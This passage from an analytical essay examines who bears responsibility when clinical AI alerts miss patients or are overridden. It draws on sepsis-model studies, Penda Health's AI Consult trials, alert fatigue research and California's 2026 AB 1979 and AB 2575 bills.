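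Staff deal with the false alarms and can complain about them, but the misses affect patients, and a patient whose score stopped at 57 doesn't know to complain that no alert was sent. A committee that responds to complaints will therefore tend to raise thresholds. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians and patients value outcomes differently, and think patients' views ultimately matter more. This is a good reason to require a named person or committee to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one patient, and to defend that figure to people who did not choose it.

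### Who was warned

A particular nurse received an alert at 05:00, but nobody received one at 02:00. An investigator who searches the log for the person who failed to act will find the nurse immediately, because only an alert leaves a record of who was warned.

Raising the threshold moves responsibility from the bedside to the committee, and lowering it moves responsibility back. Ten patients with sepsis would have had an alert at 50 but not at 60. Under the old threshold, if their treatment came late, the log would show who closed the alert. Under the new one, the only recorded decision that explains the missing alert is the committee's. A committee that mainly wanted to protect itself would set a very low threshold, so that for almost every patient who died, there was a record of a clinician dismissing a warning.

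There is some evidence that people judge a warned clinician more harshly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it.

The managers might reply that clinicians must watch their patients regardless of what the software does. As a matter of professional duty, this is correct. A nurse who saw that the patient looked seriously ill at 02:00 had to act, with or without an alert. The participants in the experiment seem to have agreed, since according to Code & Cure, a podcast on AI in medicine, radiologists gained little protection when the AI had also missed the finding.

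However, the reply does not justify the threshold. If watching the patient made a missing alert harmless, *M* would be zero and the hospital should switch the software off. The hospital runs the software because busy staff sometimes overlook sepsis, so it can't defend the threshold by assuming that they never do. The nurse can have a duty to watch the patient while the committee has a duty to choose a sensible threshold, and a failure in one duty does not excuse a failure in the other.

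Results are mixed on how much an alert adds to ordinary monitoring. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reviews a study by Gallo and colleagues of a deterioration score that triggered an alert for a nurse and a physician to meet when it reached a threshold. The researchers compared patients just above and just below the threshold, who should be nearly alike, so any difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the meeting. The share of patients who needed an escalation of care fell by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold. The same review reports a randomised study by Scott and colleagues in which an alert for septic shock made practically no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%).

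Two trials summarised in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) found that alerts led to faster treatment. Among 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *M* therefore depends on what the hospital arranges to happen after an alert, which is another decision the bedside nurse does not make.

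### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented real case is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the software flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The software found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

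The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with the disease had a 63% probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Epic disputed the study in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward nurses and physicians need a higher one. It said each health system has to balance false alarms against missed cases for each type of user.

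Epic was right that the hospital sets the threshold, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The model already missed two thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have increased the number of missed cases. TechTarget reported on another evaluation of the model, which found that thresholds of 8 to 10 reduced false alarms but left too many patients undetected and made late detection worse. The developer determines which combinations of sensitivity and specificity are available, and the hospital picks one. If all of them are poor, no choice of threshold can fix the problem, though the hospital may still be at fault for using the software.

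Other studies of the first version had more favourable, or at least more varied, results. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that linked the company's warning system to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

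In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. It performed better than the first version at the same sites, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

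To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four systems needed very different thresholds:

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more cases than the 40% it missed at 14. A developer therefore can't responsibly recommend one threshold for every hospital, and a hospital can't defend its threshold by pointing out that another hospital uses it.

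Even a local test can mislead a committee, depending on what it counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they took the highest relevant score from each stay, there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

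Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting, a common setting that suppresses further alerts for some hours after the first. With eight hours of muting, the area under the curve in the hourly analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this was probably because early false alarms silenced the software just before some patients developed sepsis. Choosing a muting rule is therefore a second threshold decision, and a less visible one. If the invented hospital muted alerts for eight hours, the nurse's click at 05:00 would have kept the software silent until 13:00, regardless of the score.

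### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to pay less attention to alerts when they receive many, especially if most are useless. It is the best argument for a high threshold, because a false alarm takes up time and also tends to make people less attentive to later alerts.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites research from one large academic health system where pop-ups interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month. They took about 71 hours of staff time in total, or roughly five seconds each. Earlier studies found that clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. In UK hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing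 vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026). That study relied partly on self-reports at a single point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused these differences.

The timing of alerts matters as well as their volume. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart for some other purpose. Research on bedside monitor alarms may not apply to decision-support alerts. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, treat the two separately because they have different sources and call for different responses.

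Clinicians override alerts for various reasons, so a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. At a threshold of 50, 190 of the invented hospital's 230 alerts are false. A nurse who dismissed every false alert and acted on every true one would override 83% of the alerts. To detect fatigue, the hospital has to look at how staff respond to the true alerts.

This also gives the managers their best defence. At the old threshold there were 40 true alerts. If staff acted on 60% of them, 24 patients benefited. At the new threshold there are 30, so staff would have to act on 80% to help the same number. Whatever share of true alerts staff acted on before, that share must rise by a third to make up for the lost alerts. If halving the false alarms raised it by more than that, the change helped patients with sepsis as well as staff, and the earlier count put too much blame on the managers. The hospital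 can check this in its logs, and managers who never did so can hardly use the benefit as a defence.

A threshold can also become unsuitable without anyone changing it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, applied a fixed threshold of 6 to the first Epic model's scores before and during the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported receiving too many. A pause has the same effect as a threshold that no patient can reach, so it also needs a named owner.

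### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Some software uses several levels of alert instead of a single cut-off. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built AI Consult, in which a language model reviews each visit as the clinician types. A green checkmark means no concerns. The clinician may open or ignore a yellow bell, but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. Even then, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

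*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda set the alert levels by writing instructions and examples for the model, since there was no number to adjust. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert. Missing details in the patient's history did too at first, but this produced too many pop-ups, so the team relaxed the rule. The researchers say the criticisms of incomplete histories were reasonable but would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked. This is the same trade-off as the choice between 50 and 60, but examining it requires reading a prompt.

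Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult's alerts. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had access then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.22 and 0.29). Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they weren't feeling better eight days later (3.8% and 4.3%, a difference that could be chance).

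Among clinicians who could see the alerts, 35–40% of visits in the first weeks ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among those who could not. Their share fell to 20% after Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues.

Clinicians seem to notice when no alert appears, which complicates the claim that silence warns nobody. Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians without it waited in case a warning was still coming. But physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with green for treatment, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. A checkmark reassures the clinician, unlike a score of 57 in an unopened chart. If the clinician then misses something, whoever decided what counts as green has contributed to the mistake.

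Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible.

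Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of these alerts were sound, false alarms can't fully explain why clinicians ignored warnings. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the software.

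### Logging the alerts that never appeared

For clinicians without access, the first Penda study ran AI Consult in what it called shadow mode, in which the model reviewed each visit and the system logged the result without displaying it. One of these clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The log contained several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, that called for closer examination of the heart and lungs. Without the shadow log, the record would have shown that the clinician missed something, with no sign that software had detected it.

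In the group whose clinicians did have access to the software, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen also died. The software generated red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably and the system did not yet record acknowledgements. Any judgement of the clinician's conduct depends heavily on whether the clinician saw those alerts.

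An absent alert can have several causes, and different people are behind them. A log should make it possible to tell them apart:

| Why no alert appeared | Whose decision lies behind it | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score was below the threshold | The committee that set the threshold | The score, the threshold in force and a link to its approval |
| An earlier alert had muted the software | Whoever set the muting rule | The score and the start and end of the muting |
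| Someone had paused the alerts | The manager who ordered the pause | The times and the reason |
| The software lacked the data for a reliable score | The developer, and the hospital if tests came late | The missing item |
| The alert existed but did not reach the screen | Whoever configured or maintained the display | The output and proof of what appeared |

Missing data are a more common cause of missed alerts than one might expect. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its second model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count available, so no threshold could have produced a usable alert for them.

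The log should record every score below the threshold with its time, and link it to what later happened to the patient. If the invented hospital had logged only alerts, it would know that 20 patients developed sepsis without one, but not that ten of them had scored between 50 and 60. Nobody could then calculate the figure of 9.5 or find out what the change had done. The comparison by Gallo and colleagues also requires scores from both sides of the threshold. Some near misses will still go uncounted. In their study of the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues could identify sepsis only in patients who eventually had cultures taken and received antibiotics. If neither the software nor the staff recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient would count as a case in which the software correctly gave no alert.

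The design record should state who approved the threshold and why, when it applied, the expected numbers of misses and false alarms, and how many false alarms the approvers would accept to avoid one miss. It also needs to show which users had alerts switched on. During the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a configuration error temporarily gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, so an investigator who relied on the study plan would have been wrong about what those clinicians could see.

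A log of silent cases also gives a hospital a way to learn which patients its alert threshold misses. Penda's clinical leaders could view the software's output for more than 8,000 model calls a day, far too many to read in time to help a particular patient. The managers of the invented hospital could not have intervened at 02:00 either. But if their log showed, month after month, patients with sepsis whose scores had peaked just below 60, they could no longer claim that they had no way of knowing the software was missing these patients.

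## Overriding the software and challenging it

Staff at the invented hospital could also have told managers that the sepsis score was missing patients, but the nurse had no way to do so from the 05:00 screen. The nurse could only close one alert about one patient and pick a reason from a menu. Developers and hospitals often cite that option as proof that a clinician is in control, so it matters what a clinician can do with it.

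### Ignoring, overriding, challenging and stopping

A clinician can decline to go along with the software in at least four ways, though people often call all of them "overriding." A clinician ignores an alert by not responding to it, and overrides it by deciding not to follow it for a particular patient. Challenging the software means sending an objection about the software itself to someone who can change or stop it. Stopping the software means switching it or its alerts off for a ward or a whole hospital.

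| Act | Who can do it | What it affects | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Anyone the alert reaches | One alert | At most, a display time with no response |
| Overriding | The clinician making the decision, sometimes only with a doctor's approval | One decision about one patient | A click, an account, a time and often a reason |
| Challenging | Anyone who notices a problem, including a patient | The software or its settings, if the recipient acts | An email, incident report or meeting note, usually outside the event log |
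| Stopping | Managers, the developer or a regulator | Every patient the software covers | A changed setting, and an order if someone wrote one |

An ignored alert is the hardest to interpret, because the record is the same whether the clinician never saw the alert or saw it and carried on. An override is better evidence, since it shows that someone using that account had the alert on the screen.

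Nurses at the University of Michigan challenged the software in 2020 when they reported that there were too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital then stopped the alerts. Staff at the invented hospital also challenged the software when they complained about false alarms, and managers responded by raising the threshold to 60. That decision affected every patient who scored in the fifties, while the nurse's override affected one patient. An investigator who reads only the event log will find the override but none of the complaints.

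### What override logs contain

Most research on override logs concerns drug alerts, which usually follow written rules. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts at a large American academic health system and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for recommendations about patients with poor kidney function. A count of overrides alone therefore doesn't show whether clinicians were right to override the alerts.

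Inappropriate overrides seem to be dangerous. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Adrian Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) assessed 2,448 overrides and considered 81.6% appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. In any review of this kind, a reviewer who knows that a patient came to harm may find the override harder to defend.

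The reasons clinicians enter are often of little use. American veterans' hospitals required prescribers to give a reason before overriding a critical drug-interaction alert. Even so, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, found that 53% of the responses to these alerts were "no reason provided". They rated only about 20% of the reasons as clinically useful for checking the order.

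Free text can contain much more, including complaints that clinicians had nowhere else to put. For *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read the comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts, and classified the 120 rules that had attracted at least ten. They found that 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. A simple search for irritated words was better than chance at identifying the faulty rules, but counting the comments was not. Many of the comments challenged the software, but clinicians had typed them into a field meant for overrides, where they would have had no effect unless somebody read them.

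It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI scores. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only six of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured effectiveness by changes in decisions or their safety, a category that includes whether clinicians accepted or overrode advice. Researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

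### What "not clinically indicated" could mean

The nurse's choice at 05:00 has several possible meanings:

- The nurse examined the patient and found no sign of sepsis.
- A doctor already knew about the patient and had decided to wait.
- The nurse thought that sepsis alerts were usually wrong and closed this one without checking.
- The nurse was in a hurry and picked the top item.

The menu records different reasons for an override in the same three words. If the nurse had examined the patient, that would count in the nurse's favour, even if the conclusion was wrong. If a doctor had decided to wait, the investigator should talk to the doctor. If the nurse distrusted the alerts, that would be partly an objection to the software, and the hospital should have heard about it before that night.

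At the threshold of 60, 76% of the alerts are false, so even a nurse who closed every one without looking would usually be right. The patient's death therefore doesn't prove that closing the alert was careless. But a 24% chance of sepsis is high for a disease that needs fast treatment, and checking a patient takes only a few minutes, so the sensible response is to check. An investigator most needs to know whether the nurse did, but the menu doesn't record this.

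A better screen would let the nurse record whether and when she had examined the patient. It would have separate options for "the alert is wrong about this patient" and "the alert is right but treatment has already started". A separate button would let her report a problem with the alert to a named person, so that she would not have to record a complaint about the software as a judgement about a patient. These questions take time too, and if the hospital required answers at every alert, staff would soon learn which answers let them finish fastest.

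Some designers make alerts very hard to override. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested such an alert in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction*. The alert was meant to keep clinicians from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

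An emergency bypass reduces this danger by letting the clinician act first and explain later. A nurse in the middle of a resuscitation, for example, should not have to answer questions before giving a drug. The log should store the times of the bypass and the explanation separately, so that nobody mistakes a later explanation for one given at the time. If staff on one ward use the bypass every day, the cause is probably a badly designed alert rather than frequent emergencies.

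### What a clinician needs in order to challenge the software

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis effectively. To do so, patients need four kinds of information: how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and health professionals. Ploug and Holm consider this less demanding than some proposed standards of explainability. For example, a patient could contest the sepsis score of 64 by pointing out that its latest blood results were seven hours old, without knowing how the model calculated the score.

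Their account covers people who cannot use the override button. The sepsis patient's family had nothing to override, but they could challenge the threshold afterwards if someone told them it existed.

Clinicians can check an older clinical score more easily than a machine-learning model, according to Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. A physician can mentally calculate a traditional score such as CURB-65, which grades the severity of pneumonia, and can see when a patient falls outside its assumptions. Even an expert cannot do this at the bedside with a model that combines several hundred measurements. Software can show which measurements raised the score, but Saleem and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate.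 They also cite research in 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found the outputs harder to interpret.

Even a well-informed clinician may be unable to use what they know. Clinicians need enough time to examine the patient and write down their objection, though in an emergency they may have to write it afterwards. They also need the authority to depart from the software's advice in the meantime. The objection has to reach someone who can change the software and must reply, and clinicians must be safe from punishment for objecting.

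*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a case at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, where most of this was missing. An alert flagged a cancer patient for sepsis, but the nurse, Melissa Beebe, was sure it was wrong. The patient had leukaemia, which can change blood counts in much the same way as an infection, and the model did not account for this. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol for flagged patients. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, which carried some risk of infection and added to the bill, but the patient did not have sepsis.

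Beebe knew one vital fact, that the patient had leukaemia, but could not find out why the model had flagged the patient. The protocol left little time to argue. She had no authority to decide alone, and the threat of discipline made it risky to try. The doctor whose approval she needed could have excused this patient from the protocol, but that override would not have prevented the same mistake with the next leukaemia patient.

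This is one nurse's account, and Beebe was also a union representative. The hospital had a serious reason for its rule, since experienced nurses can be confident and wrong, and an unnecessary blood test is usually much less harmful than untreated sepsis. The hospital could reasonably insist on the blood test and still owe Beebe an answer about the model. Part of her objection was that the alert is wrong unusually often for patients with leukaemia, which the hospital could check in its own records. The strict protocol makes a channel for such objections more important, because if nurses must follow every alert, a fault in the model affects every patient it wrongly flags.

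### Two California bills

California's legislature addressed both kinds of disagreement in 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill about clinicians' professional judgement and vetoed another. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that unions had tied their support for any Newsom presidential campaign to nine AI bills. Seven became law, and Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

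California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed clinicians' ability to exercise independent professional judgement when AI decision support informs a patient's care. According to the law firm Sheppard's summary, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), these providers also may not let AI independently perform a clinical task that the law reserves for licensed people, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in such a task. The law does not cover appointment booking or routine reminders. Medical boards handle violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

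The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill. Its author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that health care should not rely exclusively on AI to work faster and more cheaply. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used. Bonta narrowed the wording before the bill passed, and the state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the final law, according to *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

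The same report found it unclear whether the law forbids anything that hospitals now do. Spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' union gave no examples of current practices it would forbid. Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider that unions have accused of letting algorithms take over clinical work, said that its clinicians make the care decisions and its tools only assist them. If hospitals already describe their software this way, the law's effect depends largely on what counts as "reasonable steps". A hospital could add a sentence to its staff handbook at no cost, but that would change nothing. A nurse in Beebe's position would benefit far more from enough staff to check each alert and permission to disagree with it.

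One of the two main parts of AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have barred employers from retaliating against workers "based solely on" their overriding or relying on decision support while using professional judgement in direct patient care (final text, GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026). Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept the software's output. A protocol like the one at UC Davis would therefore have been a poor defence for a hospital that punished a nurse for an override.

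The other part of AB 2575, on lawsuits, would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed decision support from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that a court treats as breaking the chain between an earlier fault and the harm, so that the earlier party is no longer liable. California law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) explains. That gives defendants more reason to blame the person who was using the system, which the bill would also have limited.

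Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said that health workers were in a "double bind". In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she described workers being blamed if they follow the software and it is wrong, and risking retaliation if they override it. National Nurses United argued that companies should not be able to escape liability by scapegoating whoever was using the tool.

A coalition of physicians, hospitals, health plans and companies opposed the bill, warning in a letter to senators (California Hospital Association, *Vote NO on AB 2575*, 2026) that workers could override the software without review and that hospitals could not use peer review or discipline after a harmful override. In separate talking points, the California Hospital Association listed early sepsis detection among the benefits the bill would put at risk. The final text let hospitals discipline workers for poor care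 and left malpractice law and professional licensing alone, so it doesn't support the strongest version of the coalition's objection. But a hospital that disciplined a nurse after a bad override might still have had to prove to a state agency that it did so because of the care, not the override. The Labor Commissioner's office estimated in July that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $3 million to $7 million a year.

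The bill narrowly reached the governor. It failed in the Senate on 28 August, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 12 senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). Senators then agreed to reconsider it, and both houses approved an amended version three days later.

The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have let clinicians request a list of all the decision support in use at their workplace, with summaries of how each system produced its output, how its makers had validated it and how well it performed. The final text dropped these rights, and with them some of the information a clinician would need to challenge the software. SB 503, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires developers to give similar documentation to the organisations that use their software. From 2027 a hospital should therefore have the information,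 but its nurses may still have no right to see it.

According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom said he vetoed the bill because its "solely based on" standard was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. A set of amendments in April, which answered critics' concerns, had added the word "solely" to the standard he called impractical.

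His point about expertise has some merit. The final text stated that the Commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. However, if a hospital says it dismissed a nurse for poor care and the nurse says it was for the override, it is hard to tell who is right without judging the care. A panel with clinical members could have solved this. The veto message did not mention the provision on lawsuits, as Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

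Clinicians in California have some protection. State law already forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, which should cover many challenges to the software, though not necessarily an override. From July 2027, SB 947, another bill that Newsom signed, will prevent employers from disciplining workers on the basis of software output alone. If a hospital used software to rank its nurses by how often they overrode alerts, it would probably need other evidence to discipline those who did so most.

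### The override button as a reason for blame

In the sepsis case, AB 2575 would have helped the nurse less than its supporters might expect. The hospital could not have disciplined the nurse solely for closing the alert, but it could have done so for failing to examine the patient. The provision on lawsuits covered a failure to override, but the nurse did override the alert, which was correct, so the developer could still have argued that this broke the chain of liability. The provision fits the events at 02:00 better. If the developer argued that the nurse should have recognised sepsis despite a score of only 57, it would be relying on a failure to override a reassuring output.

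Even where the bill applied, clinicians could still have been blamed, because defendants could have presented evidence of other people's fault. Suppose a score wrongly ranks a patient as low-risk, a doctor accepts it, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the doctor. The developer would still owe compensation. If the doctor's failure to override the score counted as a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing. The bill would have ruled out only this second outcome. That modest change seems fair, because the developer made the faulty score and could foresee that some clinicians would trust it.

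The record helps create the double bind that Ortega described. Once the software has an override button, a record that a clinician followed its advice also shows that the clinician could have refused. Every accepted recommendation then counts as a decision not to override, even if the clinician never thought of it as one. The button lets clinicians protect patients from bad advice, but it also lets the developer and the hospital answer any complaint by saying that the clinician was free to refuse.

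Removing the override button would be worse, because the patient would lose a safeguard. If an alert plainly refers to the wrong patient and a doctor acts on it anyway, the doctor deserves much of the blame. But blame depends on whether the clinician could really have used the button. The argument that traceable design assigns accountability relies on the responsible party having been able to know and act otherwise, and a button on a screen does not show that they could do either. If following the alert had harmed Beebe's patient, she could hardly have claimed ignorance, since she believed that the alert was wrong. But she could have said that she had no authority to refuse on her own and would have risked her job by trying. Much of the responsibility would then have shifted to the people who wrote the protocol.

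This standard doesn't excuse every clinician, though hospitals may object that it does because clinicians are always short of time and never know everything about a model. It applies to a particular decision and can count against the clinician. The sepsis nurse had the authority to close the alert or call a doctor. If the ward was quiet and the nurse didn't look at the patient, the nurse has little excuse. If the nurse was caring for several unstable patients and had seen one false sepsis alert after another, the hospital shares the blame, because it decided how many nurses were on duty and could have told them from its data that about one alert in four was right.

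## What a clinician's acceptance of advice proves

A clinician who follows the software's advice may leave even less evidence than one who overrides it, because the log may contain only the word "accepted", an account name and a time. Suppose that a program at the invented hospital reads a patient's notes and suggests a viral infection that needs no antibiotics. A doctor clicks "accept", and the patient turns out to have bacterial pneumonia. The click fits three different histories:

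| History | What the doctor did before clicking | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Diagnosed a viral infection before reading the suggestion | None, since the doctor would have made the same mistake alone |
| Persuasion | Suspected pneumonia, checked the suggestion against the test results, and had a change of mind | It changed the diagnosis |
| Deference | Read the suggestion and checked nothing | It took the place of the doctor's own diagnosis, whatever that would have been |

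A reader can't use the log to distinguish between acceptances that differ only in what the doctor thought and checked beforehand. Some checks leave traces, such as an opened X-ray, but a doctor can open an X-ray for other reasons, or examine a patient without using a computer.

Blame depends heavily on what happened before the doctor accepted the advice. If the doctor had already settled on a viral infection, the advice was not a but-for cause of the harm, and the developer has a good defence. If the doctor changed the diagnosis after a careful check, that may be everything a competent colleague would have done, and an investigator should ask why the software produced such convincing bad advice. A doctor who checked nothing neglected a duty, unless the hospital left no time to check. The developer's lawyers will want to read "accepted" as independent agreement, while the doctor's lawyers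 will want it to mean that the advice changed the doctor's mind.

Researchers can estimate how common independent agreement is by comparing clinicians who see advice with clinicians who don't. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In 8.0% of cases, clinicians without advice chose a plan that the AI would have mentioned. The figure was 26.8% for clinicians who saw the advice. If the advice didn't deter anyone from a plan they would otherwise have chosen, about 30% of the matches among clinicians who saw it (8.0 out of 26.8) would have happened anyway. But nobody can tell which matches these were, so the estimate is of little use to an investigator with a single patient's record.

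The same experiment suggests that "accepted" and "rejected" are too crude as categories. When the advice was poor, clinicians who chose a plan one step away from it made the best choice far more often than those who chose a plan further away. A log would record a plan one step away as a rejection, although the clinician may have started from the advice and corrected it.

Persuasion and deference are also hard to separate, even by asking the people involved. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave their reasons for any change. When they changed their rating, the reasons were divided fairly evenly among the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident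 they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The clearest evidence that clinicians defer to advice comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave them wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

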